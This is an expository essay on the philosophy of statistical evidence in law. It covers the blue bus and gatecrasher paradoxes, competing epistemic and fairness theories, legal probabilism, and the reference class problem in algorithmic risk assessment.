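*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) also begins with lotteries. You hold one of a million tickets, and the winner has been drawn, but you haven't heard the result. You don't know that you lost, although the chance that you won is one in a million. Now suppose that your ticket had one chance in a thousand and that today's newspaper prints winning numbers that aren't yours. Newspapers occasionally make mistakes, so suppose the chance that you won is again one in a million. Most people would say that you now know you lost.

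If you had won, the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers, and you would not believe that you had lost. Someone who goes only by the odds would believe it anyway. Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Evidence is sensitive in the same sense if it would not have existed had the claim been false. (Statisticians use "sensitivity" for something else, the rate of true positives.)

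If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but a court that relied on the company's share of the route would still have held the company liable. This is close to Wells's idea about mock jurors.

The witness's advantage depends on how often she is wrong about each colour. Allen (2021), in *Naturalized Epistemology and the Law of Evidence Revisited*, objected that nobody knows this about a real witness. Someone who calls every bus blue is right 80 percent of the time on a route where 80 percent of the buses are blue, but she would also call a red bus blue. The witness in the second lawsuit has an advantage only because the example stipulates that she is equally accurate with both colours.

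A verdict can also be sensitive when a court should not reach it. In one of Blome-Tillmann's examples, Sarah is on her way to watch a game in the pub when she sees people getting into the stadium without paying, and joins them. Security cameras photograph her inside, where 70 percent of the crowd are gatecrashers. If she had not gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. A verdict against her is therefore sensitive, but the court has no evidence against her that it doesn't also have against everyone else in the crowd.

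In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the philosopher Martin Smith imagined a witness who truthfully reports seeing a blue bus but, because of a private grudge, would have blamed the Blue Bus Company whatever she saw. Her testimony is insensitive because she would have given it even if it were false, but a court that does not know about the grudge does nothing wrong by relying on it. A false belief can never be sensitive, since the person holds it even though it is false. Blome-Tillmann pointed out that if verdicts had to be sensitive, a court could therefore never meet the standard of proof and still be mistaken.

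In *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, Enoch and Spectre replied that they had claimed only that sensitivity explains the central cases. A few odd gatecrashers no more refute that claim than a healthy smoker refutes the claim that smoking causes cancer. They also proposed holding the crime and the trial fixed, and asking what the court would have done if Sarah had been innocent but still on trial with much the same evidence. It would have found against her. This accounts for Sarah's case, but they decide what to hold fixed by consulting the intuitions about cases that the theory is based on, so those cases can't also be independent support for it.

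A more serious objection from Smith is that a court could not apply the test. Suppose a hundred people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that only one of them paid. The police stop Joe with a television. If Joe stole it on impulse when he saw the looting, he would otherwise have left without one, so the evidence against him is sensitive. If he is the customer who paid, it isn't. The court would have to know whether Joe was guilty to know whether the evidence was good enough to convict him.

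The theory handles DNA evidence well. If the defendant had not been the source of the blood, his profile would almost certainly not have matched, and Enoch and Spectre count this in the theory's favour.

Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. In their view, choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. They defend the legal distinction between statistical and individualized evidence by its effect on people's incentives to obey the law, and they repeat in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* that the theory of knowledge alone does not justify it.

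### Safety

A belief is safe if, roughly, the person could not easily have held it and been wrong. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard has applied this idea to legal verdicts, and the legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers safety to sensitivity.

Pardo's case for safety includes a drug trial, which Enoch and Spectre discuss. The crime requires 500 grams of a drug, and a chemist whose method overstates weights by up to a gram testifies that the defendant had more than a kilogram. If the defendant had been barely innocent, with 499.5 grams, the chemist might well have reported more than 500, and the court would have convicted him. The conviction therefore looks insensitive, although nobody should worry about a one-gram error in a kilogram. It is safe, because the defendant could not easily have had half as much.

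Enoch and Spectre answered that 499.5 grams may not be the right comparison. A dealer who didn't have a kilogram might have had none, or the drug might come in packets of 200 grams.

Safety gives the expected result in the first lawsuit. Red buses use the route, so a red one could easily have hit the pedestrian, and the court would still have had the same evidence. The second lawsuit is harder because a witness who gets one bus in five wrong could, it seems, easily have been wrong about this one. A defender of safety can reply that how easily something could have happened does not depend on how often it happens. The witness's average may include foggy nights, and on this clear night she may not have been close to making a mistake. But the court in this example knows only her average error rate.

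Lotteries show why safety theorists distinguish how easily something could happen from how often it happens. A win is very improbable, but only a few balls have to fall differently for it to happen. If a chance DNA match is like a win, then no match is rare enough to make a conviction safe. Ross names Pritchard among the philosophers hostile to convictions that rest on a cold hit alone. Safe beliefs are also always true, so a court's honest mistake is as much a problem for safety as it is for sensitivity.

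Enoch and Spectre asked why anyone who values safety because it makes verdicts reliable should not simply require reliability instead. Statistical evidence can be extremely reliable, so requiring only reliability would bring back the original puzzle.

### What a mistake would leave unexplained

Smith proposes that evidence gives a claim "normic support" if a situation where the evidence is true and the claim false would need more explanation than one where both are true. If you see what looks like a sheep in a meadow and there is no sheep, something must explain the mistake, such as a trick of the light or a dog in disguise. If ticket 72 wins a lottery of 100 tickets, the win needs no such explanation, because some ticket had to win.

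If the witness reports a blue bus and the bus was red, there must be some explanation. Perhaps she lied, or a red company's bus carried a blue logo. If the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the buses and a red one hit the pedestrian, no such explanation is needed, because the accident was simply one of those that red buses cause. The witness's report therefore gives normic support to the claim that the bus was blue, while the company's share of the buses does not.

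The test depends only on the evidence before the court, so neither a secret grudge nor the discovery that a credible witness was wrong changes the result. This is an advantage over sensitivity and safety.

Allen replied that once the court knows how often a witness is wrong, another mistake by her is no more abnormal than another accident involving a red bus. Lawyers challenge most witnesses at trial, so he concluded that hardly any testimony would have normic support. This goes too far, because when a witness is wrong, something made her report differ from what happened, even if it was only poor light. A red bus's accident also has causes, such as bad brakes, but they don't explain why the evidence misled the court. Still, the contrast weakens as the mistakes become more ordinary, and Enoch and colleagues complain that nobody has a good account of when something calls for an explanation.

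DNA evidence is a bigger problem for Smith's standard. If one person in 10 million has a certain profile, an innocent man who has it is like someone with a winning lottery ticket. His match is a coincidence that needs no special explanation, however rare the profile. According to Allen, Smith concedes that the DNA cases conflict with his standard and could be "a reason for resisting the standard".

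### Knowledge and the possibility of an exception

Other philosophers take the lottery cases to show that a court needs knowledge. Sarah Moss argues that a civil court must know that the defendant is more likely than not to be liable. In her discussion of the gatecrasher, which Allen quotes, the count of spectators can justify a 50.1 percent degree of belief that the defendant didn't pay. But the court cannot rule out that he is an exception to the generalisation, so it does not know that he, in particular, probably didn't pay.

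On Georgi Gardiner's account, evidence meets the standard of proof if it eliminates the relevant alternatives, which are the ways of being wrong that a court has to take seriously. A stricter standard makes more alternatives relevant.

In the first lawsuit, the obvious alternative is that the bus was red. The company's share of the route does not rule this out, but the witness's report does, as long as the court has no serious reason to doubt her. A stated error rate of 20 percent may be such a reason. Both accounts therefore work better for an ordinary credible witness than for one with a known error rate.

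Allen objected that if a defendant can defeat a statistic by claiming to be an exception, the same claim should defeat a fallible witness's testimony. Moss has answered that jurors can know things once they set aside unreasonable doubts, such as the possibility of mind-controlling demons. Allen found this unhelpful without a way to tell which doubts are unreasonable.

He also argued that American law does not require jurors to reach knowledge. He searched online for model jury instructions from all 50 states, and none that he found includes that requirement. The instructions support his claim less than he suggests, because they tell jurors to be persuaded without saying what should persuade them. *Holland v. United States* (1954) is better evidence against a requirement that the prosecution eliminate every reasonable alternative, because in that case the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a rule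 that circumstantial evidence must exclude every reasonable hypothesis except guilt.

Nobody can know something false, so a jury that convicts an innocent person on strong evidence would fail a knowledge standard. Moss's version for civil cases partly avoids this problem, since a court might know that a claim is probable even if the claim later proves false.

### How complete the evidence is

Cohen, who invented the gatecrasher case, proposed replacing ordinary probability in court with a scale of inductive support. A claim ranks higher on this scale as it survives more tests that could have refuted it. Counting the spectators does not test anything about the particular man the organisers sue, so it gives the claim against him very little support.

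A related idea is the weight of evidence, meaning how much of the relevant evidence a court has, regardless of which way it points. You might put the chance of heads at 50 percent both for a coin you have tossed a thousand times and for one you have never seen, but you have much more evidence about the first. The legal scholar Dale Nance has used this idea to argue that the law should push parties to produce the best evidence they can.

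The share of the buses has little weight because so much other evidence is missing. Allen listed what the plaintiff in the real *Smith* case could have looked for, including the company's schedules, its drivers' accounts, other eyewitnesses and the number of private buses in the area. A lone witness is not much evidence either, so weight distinguishes the two lawsuits less sharply than the other theories do. But lawyers can question her about the light, the distance and her eyesight, and her answers add to what the court knows.

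Steele and Colyvan's *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes* (2023) develops a similar idea within ordinary probability. When a case rests on one statistical model, a court can doubt the model itself, for example because its figures may be wrong or may describe a different time of day. Steele and Colyvan call this meta-uncertainty, and in their view a bare statistic differs from other evidence only in how open it is to such doubt.

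They also distrust the comparison between the bus and the witness. In their version, both probabilities are 60 percent, and readers must assume that nobody will check a bus timetable, although doing so would take almost no effort. People who reject the statistic may simply be rejecting this assumption.

The hardest cases for this approach are those where no more evidence exists. If the grainy film of the prisoners' attack is all that anyone will ever have, its incompleteness is no longer a reason to acquit. Steele and Colyvan suspect that people's reluctance to convict comes partly from the unfairness of convicting one man when 100 are equally likely to be guilty, and they report no strong intuition against convicting all 100. According to Allen, David Kaye similarly argued that courts in civil cases should encourage parties to produce more evidence when it is available and decide on the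 statistic when it is not. These positions are consistent, but anyone who still thinks it wrong to convict the hundredth prisoner, who took no part, needs another theory.

### Comparing explanations

Ronald Allen, who with Smiciklas defended the use of statistics in American courts, thinks the search for a special property of evidence is a mistake. Under the theory of relative plausibility, which he developed with Pardo, a court compares the explanations the parties offer rather than working out the probability of a claim. The more plausible explanation wins a civil case, while a criminal conviction requires a plausible explanation of guilt and no plausible explanation of innocence.

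Allen mainly argues that this account describes what happens in litigation. Federal courts require a plausible claim at the outset, lawyers prepare a theory of the case, and appeal judges check a verdict by comparing it with the alternatives. A probabilistic treatment of a whole trial would need base rates and likelihoods that nobody has, and a calculation that no juror could do.

A blue bus would explain why a witness reported one, so the pedestrian wins the second lawsuit unless the company discredits the witness. In the first lawsuit, neither side's story explains the company's share of the route. Allen calls that statistic "lousy evidence" because a company with 70 percent of the buses, the figure in his version, may have better drivers or rarely use that street. But if a thorough study of routes, drivers and accident records put the chance that the bus was blue at 70 percent, he would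 rate it at least as highly as a witness known to be right 70 percent of the time. He thinks the two kinds of evidence seem different because courts, by convention, presume that witnesses are reliable until someone attacks them, whereas a statistic's margin of error is visible from the start.

The theory's weak point is the word "plausible". If a high frequency makes an explanation more plausible, then a strong enough statistic is sufficient to win a case, and the theory gives the same answer as ordinary probability. If it doesn't, defenders of the theory have to explain why a frequency is such strong evidence in DNA cases. Allen accepts that a high frequency can make an explanation more plausible. If the statistic is reliable, no other evidence exists and a verdict would not harm incentives, he expects an American court to find for the plaintiff, though not in every case. On this view, the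 only thing left to explain about the first lawsuit is why so many people disagree.

A more formal comparison, which Ross calls the likelihood theory, uses only the likelihood ratio. The witness's ratio is 4. The ratio for the company's share is 1, because the share is the same whichever bus was responsible, so the pedestrian loses the first lawsuit. This distinguishes the two lawsuits, but only by ignoring the base rate. On a route where 95 percent of the buses are red, the pedestrian would still win on the witness's word, even though the bus was probably red.

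### Ross's puzzle about several statistics

Ross added the tyre marks and the hubcap to the blue bus case to test these theories. If one frequency lacks some essential property, several frequencies together should lack it too, but it is hard to accept that the pedestrian should still lose with this added evidence.

Ross also gives a criminal version, in which 99 of 100 prisoners kill a guard and all 100 escape. Police recapture one of them, and his DNA matches the main profile on a knife from the scene, with a 1 in 10 million chance of a random match. Ross finds it hard to accept that a jury could not convict the prisoner.

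Theories that rely on lotteries seem to have the most trouble with this. Winning three 100-ticket lotteries in a row is as likely as winning one lottery with a million tickets. If you can't know that you will lose the big lottery, you presumably can't know that you won't win all three small ones. So dividing the chance of error among several statistics should not affect whether a court has knowledge, or a safe or sensitive belief.

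The tyre marks and the hubcap would very probably have been different if a red bus had caused the accident, because only 5 percent of red buses have those tyres and 2 percent have that hubcap. If the two are independent, a red bus would have left both about once in a thousand times. Ross writes that the evidence would be the same if a red bus had caused the accident, but this is true only of the company's share of the route. A verdict that relies on the marks and the hubcap is therefore sensitive under the definition that Enoch and colleagues use. This evidence can also pass Thomson's test, since the bus's tyres caused the marks.

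In practice, combining bare statistics means narrowing the group they describe. Suppose the Blue Bus Company runs 75 percent of the buses on a route, 85 percent of those at night and 90 percent of those on Tuesday nights. A court can't multiply these figures as if they were independent clues, because each describes a narrower group than the last. The court ends up with a single frequency, the 90 percent for Tuesday nights.

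Ross's example counts against anyone who objects to evidence merely because its strength is a frequency. It also counts against normic support, because a red bus that happened to have the same tyres and hubcap would be a coincidence, not an abnormality. Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn's theory allows for DNA evidence by holding that a statistic becomes different in kind when the chance of error falls to around 1 in 10 million. The bus evidence has a much higher chance of error, yet it seems ample for a civil claim.

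Ross's own explanation is psychological. Research by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie suggests that jurors turn evidence into a story. Tyre marks and a hubcap make it easy to picture a blue bus braking and losing a hubcap, and an innocent explanation needs several coincidences. Ross suspects that this vividness is a bias. If so, people should not trust their feeling that the extra statistics change things. But a witness also provides a vivid story, so the same suspicion applies to the preference for witnesses over bare statistics. Ross considers the reply that courts should respect the preference anyway to keep public confidence, but does not find it entirely satisfying.

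### When a frequency is the best evidence there is

Toxic torts are lawsuits over illness or injury from drugs, chemicals and similar causes. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* argues that courts have no general objection to statistics, because they treat purely statistical evidence as sufficient for liability in these cases.

Allen describes how a federal appeals court reasoned in lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Limb defects occur in about one birth in a thousand, and the court required proof that the rate was more than two in a thousand among children whose mothers took the drug. If a drug exactly doubles the rate, half of the exposed children with the defect would have had it anyway, so the probability that the drug caused any one child's defect is 50 percent. If the drug multiplies the rate by five, the probability is 80 percent, the same as in the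 two bus lawsuits.

A court that accepted a study's rate as proof that a drug caused a child's defect would be relying on a group frequency to decide what happened to one child. The verdict would be insensitive, because the study's rate would be the same even if this child's defect had another cause. Thomson's account handles the case better, because the mother took the drug, and that would explain the defect the way a drunken party would explain a taxi's swerving. A bus company's share of a route could not explain an accident in this way.

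| Theory | 80 percent share of the buses | Witness who is right 80 percent of the time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal connection | Not enough: the share has no causal link to the accident | Enough: a blue bus would explain her report | Statistics that the defendant happened to cause |
| Sensitivity | Not enough: the share would be the same if the bus were red | Enough, if she is equally good with both colours | A court often cannot tell whether its evidence is sensitive |
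| Safety | Not enough: a red bus could easily have been responsible | Doubtful: she is wrong one time in five | DNA matches and honest mistakes |
| Normic support | Not enough: a red bus would need no special explanation | Enough, though less clearly once her error rate is known | DNA matches |
| Knowledge and relevant alternatives | Not enough: the evidence does not rule out a red bus | Enough for a credible witness, doubtful with a known error rate | Which doubts are reasonable |
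| Weight of evidence | Usually not enough, because obvious evidence is missing | Also thin, though lawyers can question her | Cases where no more evidence exists |
| Relative plausibility | Usually not enough, but a thorough statistical study could be | Enough, unless the company discredits her | What makes an explanation plausible |

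## Is it unfair to judge a person by what others like them have done?

Doctors treat patients based on what happened to earlier patients, and nobody objects that the figures describe other people. Pundik's *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom* uses this example to challenge the view that a statistic shows too little to support a verdict. If it is faulty to draw conclusions about a person from facts about a group, it should be just as faulty when people do so to make predictions.

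In his own example, the prosecution supports its case against a man by showing that crimes with illegal firearms are common in the man's neighbourhood. Many people think the jury should not hear this, even as a small part of a larger case. They may be right even if the evidence is accurate and relevant, because a court can draw a sound inference and still treat someone unfairly or encourage bad behaviour.

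### Why buy a ticket?

Enoch and colleagues justify the law's suspicion of bare statistics by its effect on incentives. John is outside a stadium where 98 percent of the crowd get in without paying. Suppose a ticket costs $20 and a gatecrasher who loses in court pays $100. If the court relies on the attendance ratio, John will lose whether or not he buys a ticket, so buying one only adds $20 to his costs.

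Now suppose the court ignores the ratio and relies on cameras, which identify 30 percent of gatecrashers and wrongly pick out 1 percent of the people who paid. Climbing the fence costs John $30 on average, and buying a ticket costs him $21. In general, he saves money by paying only if

(chance of losing if he climbs − chance of losing if he pays) × penalty > ticket price

| What the court relies on | John's average cost if he pays | John's average cost if he climbs |
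|---|---|---|
| The ratio, when 98 percent did not pay | $120 | $100 |
| The ratio, when 98 percent paid | $20 | $0 |
| The cameras | $21 | $30 |
| No evidence, so nobody is liable | $20 | $0 |

The argument adapts the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's explanation of why criminal courts usually exclude evidence of bad character at trial but consider it at sentencing. A man deciding whether to steal cannot change the record he already has. If the jury will hold that record against him whether or not he steals, the threat of conviction deters him less.

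The last row of the table shows a gap in the argument. If the ratio is the only evidence there will ever be, rejecting it gives John no more reason to pay and leaves the organisers with nothing. Accepting the ratio weakens John's incentive to pay only when it displaces evidence that depends on what he did. A court could accept ratios only from organisers who have no better evidence, but then organisers would have less reason to issue tickets or install cameras.

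Enoch and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Other people will gatecrash whether or not John does, but someone who decides against a murder has usually prevented it, so there is no trial at which a statistic could count against him. A person with a clean record who knows that courts will consider records has an extra reason to keep it clean. Evidence of motive, like a bad record, exists before the crime, and few people object to it. Enoch and Fisher (2015), in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, propose that whether statistical evidence is admissible should depend on the type of offence. Enoch and colleagues see no practical reason to reject a statistic that does not weaken incentives.

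This makes the objection a matter of policy. But a spectator who bought a ticket and still lost in court would object because he thought the court had wronged him, not because of how the judgment would affect next week's crowd.

### The right to be treated as an individual

Barbara Underwood, a law professor, made an early version of that complaint in "Law and the Crystal Ball" (1979), which compares statistical formulas with personal judgement in decisions such as parole. In her view, predicting what a person will do threatens their autonomy by treating them as an object whose behaviour is already settled. A parole officer's hunch does this as much as a points table does. She thought the threat was smaller when the prediction depends on things the person controls. By that test, the PSA's count of missed hearings is easier to defend than its use of a person's age at arrest.

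David Wasserman later applied the idea to trials. He argued that a court that relies on what other people did disregards the defendant's ability to act differently from them. Enoch and colleagues reject the related charge that courts would be punishing people for belonging to a group. A court punishes the defendant for the crime, whatever evidence it uses. It can also infer that John probably climbed the fence while accepting that he could have chosen not to.

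Two philosophers have tried to define more precisely what it means to treat someone as an individual. For Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011), it means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. On this view, a court that searched for other evidence and found only a frequency would do no wrong by using it. Benjamin Eidelson sets a more demanding standard. The decision-maker must give reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has used their autonomy to shape their own life, and must not judge them in a way that belittles their capacity to choose. A prosecutor who cited the neighbourhood's firearm crimes but ignored the defendant's years of campaigning against guns would fail the first condition. If the prosecutor weighed both, the defendant's grounds for objecting would be less clear.

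The philosopher Renée Jorgensen interprets the right differently, as an entitlement to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. Her version permits statistical prediction but requires that citizens be able to anticipate which facts about them will count and deliberately avoid them. It also rules out using unchosen properties, or signs of distributive injustice, as evidence that someone broke the law. The firearm figures meet these requirements poorly, since people often live in a dangerous neighbourhood because they cannot afford to leave. Past convictions meet them better, so long as the convictions were sound. But if people can easily avoid a predictor, they can also do so while continuing to offend, which would make it less accurate.

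None of this explains why people hesitate to hold the Blue Bus Company liable, because a company has no life to shape.

### Can a free act have a probability?

Pundik assumes that courts should punish only people who are to blame, and that people are to blame only for what they do freely. He adopts a libertarian view of free will, on which an act is not free if causes outside the person's control determined it.

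In one of his examples, radiation gives everyone exposed to it, including Richard, blotchy skin and an irresistible urge to attack people. A hospital that notices the blotches can reasonably restrain him. But a prosecutor might also use the blotches to prove that Richard, and not someone else, committed an earlier assault. The blotches are evidence against Richard only because the radiation causes violence, and if the radiation caused this assault, he is not to blame for it.

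Another kind of radiation always causes blotches but produces the urge in only 80 percent of cases. Stephen has the blotches. If the radiation made him attack someone, he is not to blame. If it did not, the blotches are irrelevant to what he did, and a jury would be wrong to treat them as evidence. The blotches therefore make it more likely that Stephen was violent only by making it more likely that he was violent and blameless.

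Neighbourhoods do not affect people the way radiation does, so Pundik needs two further claims. The first is that any inference from a group to a person's conduct assumes a causal link, either direct or through a common cause. Without one, nobody could separate useful correlations from accidents such as the almost perfect match between Maine's divorce rate and American margarine consumption. The second is that a free act has no probability. If a man outside a bank has strong reasons both to rob it and to walk away, and his choice is free, Pundik thinks that even someone who knew every fact about him could not estimate how likely he was to rob it. On this view, the causes that make someone's morning coffee habit predictable also make it unfree.

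The second claim is hard to accept. As Pundik acknowledges, most philosophers who share his general view of freedom think free acts can have probabilities. Poverty, or friends who carry guns, may make a crime more likely without making it irresistible. If so, a jury can consistently treat the defendant's background as evidence and still blame him. The theory also seems to imply that habitual criminals become less blameworthy as they become more predictable, unless the blame can be traced to earlier free choices.

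Pundik argues that criminal courts implicitly assume this kind of freedom when they determine guilt, and that the assumption would justify excluding predictive evidence. He does not try to prove that people have such freedom. In *Predictive Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Pundik (2023) goes further and argues that criminal law should treat people as having unpredictable free will even if they do not.

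His account allows forecasts on questions other than guilt, but relying on a forecast conflicts with blaming the person for the predicted act. On this view, a judge who detains a man because he will probably commit an assault is treating the assault as something he would not do freely, so the judge could not consistently blame him for committing it. A single prison sentence based on both what the man deserves and how dangerous he is would combine blaming him with treating his future conduct as unfree.

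### Who suffers from the mistakes?

Suppose that 1,000 innocent people stand trial on firearms charges, 500 from each of two neighbourhoods, and that courts wrongly convict five from each. The courts then begin to admit local crime rates as evidence. Juries become more willing to convict people from the neighbourhood with more crime and less willing to convict people from the other, so they now wrongly convict seven from the first and one from the second. The total falls from ten to eight, but an innocent defendant from the higher-crime neighbourhood now has a 1.4 percent chance of conviction, seven times that of an innocent defendant from the other.

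Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil (2020) argue that judging a defendant by what similar people have done violates a right to equal protection. They say an innocent defendant should not face a higher risk of mistaken conviction, assessed in advance, than other innocent defendants on similar charges. They think profile evidence imposes such a risk, while eyewitness reports and physical traces do not.

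The contrast is less sharp in practice. Witnesses are worse at recognising people of another race, so eyewitness evidence also exposes some innocent people to more risk than others. Someone who did not know which neighbourhood they would live in might well prefer eight wrongful convictions to ten. For Di Bello and O'Neil, that preference would not settle whether the evidence is fair, because the lower total comes with a higher risk for innocent defendants from the first neighbourhood.

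Jorgensen, writing as Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, made a related argument in 2020 about racial generalizations. Someone who meets a Salvadoran man at a school and assumes that he is a janitor, because most Salvadorans who work there are, may be relying on a true generalization. If the man is a teacher, the mistake may do little harm to the person who made it, but he and others like him have to put up with it from many people. Jorgensen concludes that the amount of harm affects how much justification the assumption needs, and that a high probability may not be enough.

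Her argument depends on repetition, so it applies most directly to a system that handles many cases in the same way. A juror who distrusts people from one neighbourhood sits on few trials, but if thousands of judges consult one score, its mistakes can fall on the same group in every court. Critics of COMPAS say this happens to Black defendants who do not reoffend.

### The case for going by the probability

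A private person who knows only that 80 percent of the buses are blue can decline to form an opinion about which bus caused the accident, but a court can't, because the pedestrian loses if it doesn't find against the company. Ross emphasizes this difference in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (2021), where he argues that legal theory must consider the particular tasks of legal systems as well as the norms for individual believers.

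In 100 such cases, a court that always finds against the company makes 60 fewer mistakes than a court that never does. Someone who prefers the second policy has to justify the 60 additional mistakes to the people whose cases the court gets wrong.

Legal probabilism is the view that a standard of proof is a threshold of probability. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan published a qualified defence of it in 2019. One way to derive the threshold is to compare the expected costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the defendant is liable, H the cost of wrongly holding someone liable, and L the cost of wrongly letting someone off. Finding against the defendant has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, and finding for them has an expected cost of p × L. The first is smaller when

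p > H / (H + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which matches the preponderance standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on where p comes from, so a court that accepts an 80 percent probability based on a witness should also accept one based on the company's share.

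Frederick Schauer, a law professor, rejected the idea that courts could avoid generalizations. In a passage of *Profiles, Probabilities and Stereotypes* (2003) that Pundik quotes, he wrote that avoiding them is "simply not possible at all". When a jury believes a witness, it applies to her what it knows about how well other people see at night and how often they lie. Someone who objects to group evidence as such therefore objects to nearly all evidence.

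Schauer's point shows that courts cannot judge people without generalizing, but it does not make every generalization acceptable. A jury generalizes about witnesses when it believes the witness, but it holds other residents' crimes against the defendant when it relies on the neighbourhood's crime rate. Schauer accepted that a society may have good reasons to forbid some accurate generalizations, including some about race.

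Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, also criticises the examples that dominate the debate, the gatecrasher and the prisoners. He asks what the statistics in them are supposed to be evidence of. A real prosecutor has to accuse a prisoner of doing something in particular, such as holding the guard's arms or striking him, and the 24 in 25 figure doesn't show what any one man did. This may explain some of the reluctance to convict. It explains less about the bus case, where the pedestrian can say exactly when, where and how the accident happened, but not whose bus it was.

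### The company that always pays

Counting mistakes doesn't show who pays for the losses. Suppose Blue's buses cause 80 accidents and its rival's cause 20, nobody can trace the bus in any of them, and each accident costs a pedestrian $50,000.

| Policy | Mistaken judgments | Blue pays | The rival pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always find against Blue | 20 | $5 million | Nothing |
| Never find against Blue | 80 | Nothing | Nothing |
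| Find against Blue in 80 cases chosen at random | 32 | $4 million | Nothing |
| Charge each company its share, as in *Sindell* | Each judgment covers both companies | $4 million | $1 million |

The policy with the fewest mistaken judgments makes Blue pay $1 million for harm its rival caused. If the court chooses cases at random, Blue pays only for the harm it caused, but the court makes more mistakes and 20 pedestrians get nothing. Only the market-share rule compensates every pedestrian without overcharging Blue.

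The incentives differ somewhat from those in the stadium case. If Blue always pays, each accident its drivers prevent saves it $50,000, so it still has full reason to be careful, while its rival saves nothing by being careful. Blue could also escape liability by splitting into two companies with 40 percent of the buses each, since neither would then be more likely than not to have caused any given accident. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on companies is an open question that depends on the details of each case.

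A legal probabilist can account for the unfairness by treating a mistake against Blue as worse than a mistake against a pedestrian, which raises H and therefore the threshold. To reject a claim that is 80 percent probable, a court would have to consider a mistake against Blue more than four times as bad. That is hard to defend when both mistakes cost someone $50,000 and the company can insure itself or spread the cost over its fares. To acquit one of Nesson's 25 prisoners, a jury would have to think convicting an innocent man of murder is more than 24 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and many people would readily agree.

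## Is a machine's prediction about one person statistical or individualized?

The evidence against the Blue Bus Company is a single number, its share of the buses on the route, which would be the same for every accident there. A risk tool can use many facts about the person being judged. COMPAS uses up to 137 features of a person's file, according to *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen, 2021), and some machine-learning systems use thousands. A score based on so many facts about one person may seem to have little in common with a bus company's share of a route.

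Jorgensen thinks the reasoning behind a prediction has the same structure however many facts go into it. The first prediction tools of this kind, which helped parole boards in Chicago in 1933, sorted prisoners into about nine groups and reported how often police had rearrested past members of each. A modern tool estimates how often other people with a person's features had the outcome, then applies that frequency to the person. Jorgensen calls this actuarial inference. More features make the description of the group longer, but the frequency still comes from what other people did.

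### One man in four groups

Daniel, a hypothetical prisoner, is 24, has two convictions and is applying for parole. He worked and finished drug treatment in prison. His brother has also been in prison. The parole board has records of 1,000 men released from prison at 24 with two convictions.

| Group | Men | Rearrested within two years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same age and record | 1,000 | 600 | 60 percent |
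| Also worked and finished treatment | 200 | 60 | 30 percent |
| Also have a brother who has been in prison | 150 | 120 | 80 percent |
| All of these | 6 | 3 | 50 percent |

Every rate is a correct count, and Daniel belongs to all four groups. A reference class is the group whose frequency is used to assign a probability to one person. The reference class problem is that the probability depends on which group is chosen.

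The 30 percent figure is fairly clearly better than the 60 percent figure, which leaves out two things the board knows about Daniel, because men who shared them did much better. But the 30 percent figure leaves out his brother, and the 80 percent figure leaves out his work and treatment. The last group matches Daniel on all of these facts, but it contains only six men. Its 95 percent confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 percent of samples, runs from roughly 19 to 81 percent.

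The brother is a plausible addition, because *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy, 2026) lists the criminality of friends or family among the variables that can raise a person's score, along with financial stress, parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence.

When too few men match on every fact, a tool can combine the facts with a formula. The odds of rearrest are 3 to 2 among all 1,000 men and 4 to 1 among those with a brother who has been in prison, which is 8/3 times as high. Suppose the same factor applies among men who worked and finished treatment. Their odds are 3 to 7, so the odds for those who also have such a brother would be 8 to 7, or about a 53 percent chance of rearrest.

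The 53 percent figure for new arrests among men like Daniel was calculated, not observed in an actual group. The calculation assumes that the factor is the same for both groups, and six men are too few to test that assumption. Treatment might do less, for example, for a man who goes home to a brother who sells drugs. A system with thousands of inputs relies on assumptions like this for nearly everyone, because hardly any two people share all the inputs.

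The relevant group can consist of cases from the person's own life instead of other people. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014), a statistician's survey of what the phrase could mean, gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are sensible, and they will usually differ.

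### When the group has one member

If the board keeps adding facts about Daniel, the group eventually contains only him. Its rearrest rate will be either 0 or 100 percent, and nobody can know which until the two years are over. Dawid considers whether the rate might settle at a stable value, the person's "deep" risk, before the group gets that small, and finds little reason to expect it. Even a coin toss might be perfectly predictable to someone who knew enough about the thumb, the coin and the air.

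Even large amounts of data on who reoffends do not show whether a 60 percent risk applies to each person or only to the group. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) compares two imaginary populations. In one, every offender has a 60 percent chance of reoffending. In the other, 60 percent of offenders are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. If a researcher picks two people at random from either population, there is a 36 percent chance that both reoffend, a 48 percent chance that exactly one does, and a 16 percent chance that neither does. Larger random samples would also look the same in both populations.

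Repeated observations of the same people could distinguish the populations, because people whose behavior was fixed in advance would act the same way every time. Researchers in one project came close by interviewing 132 mentally ill people every week about violence and other life events, but parole data usually contain only one outcome per person.

A 60 percent forecast can therefore be exactly right about a group and wrong about every member of it. For the same reason, calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, can be tested only on groups. If police arrest Daniel after a 30 percent forecast, the forecast may still have been good.

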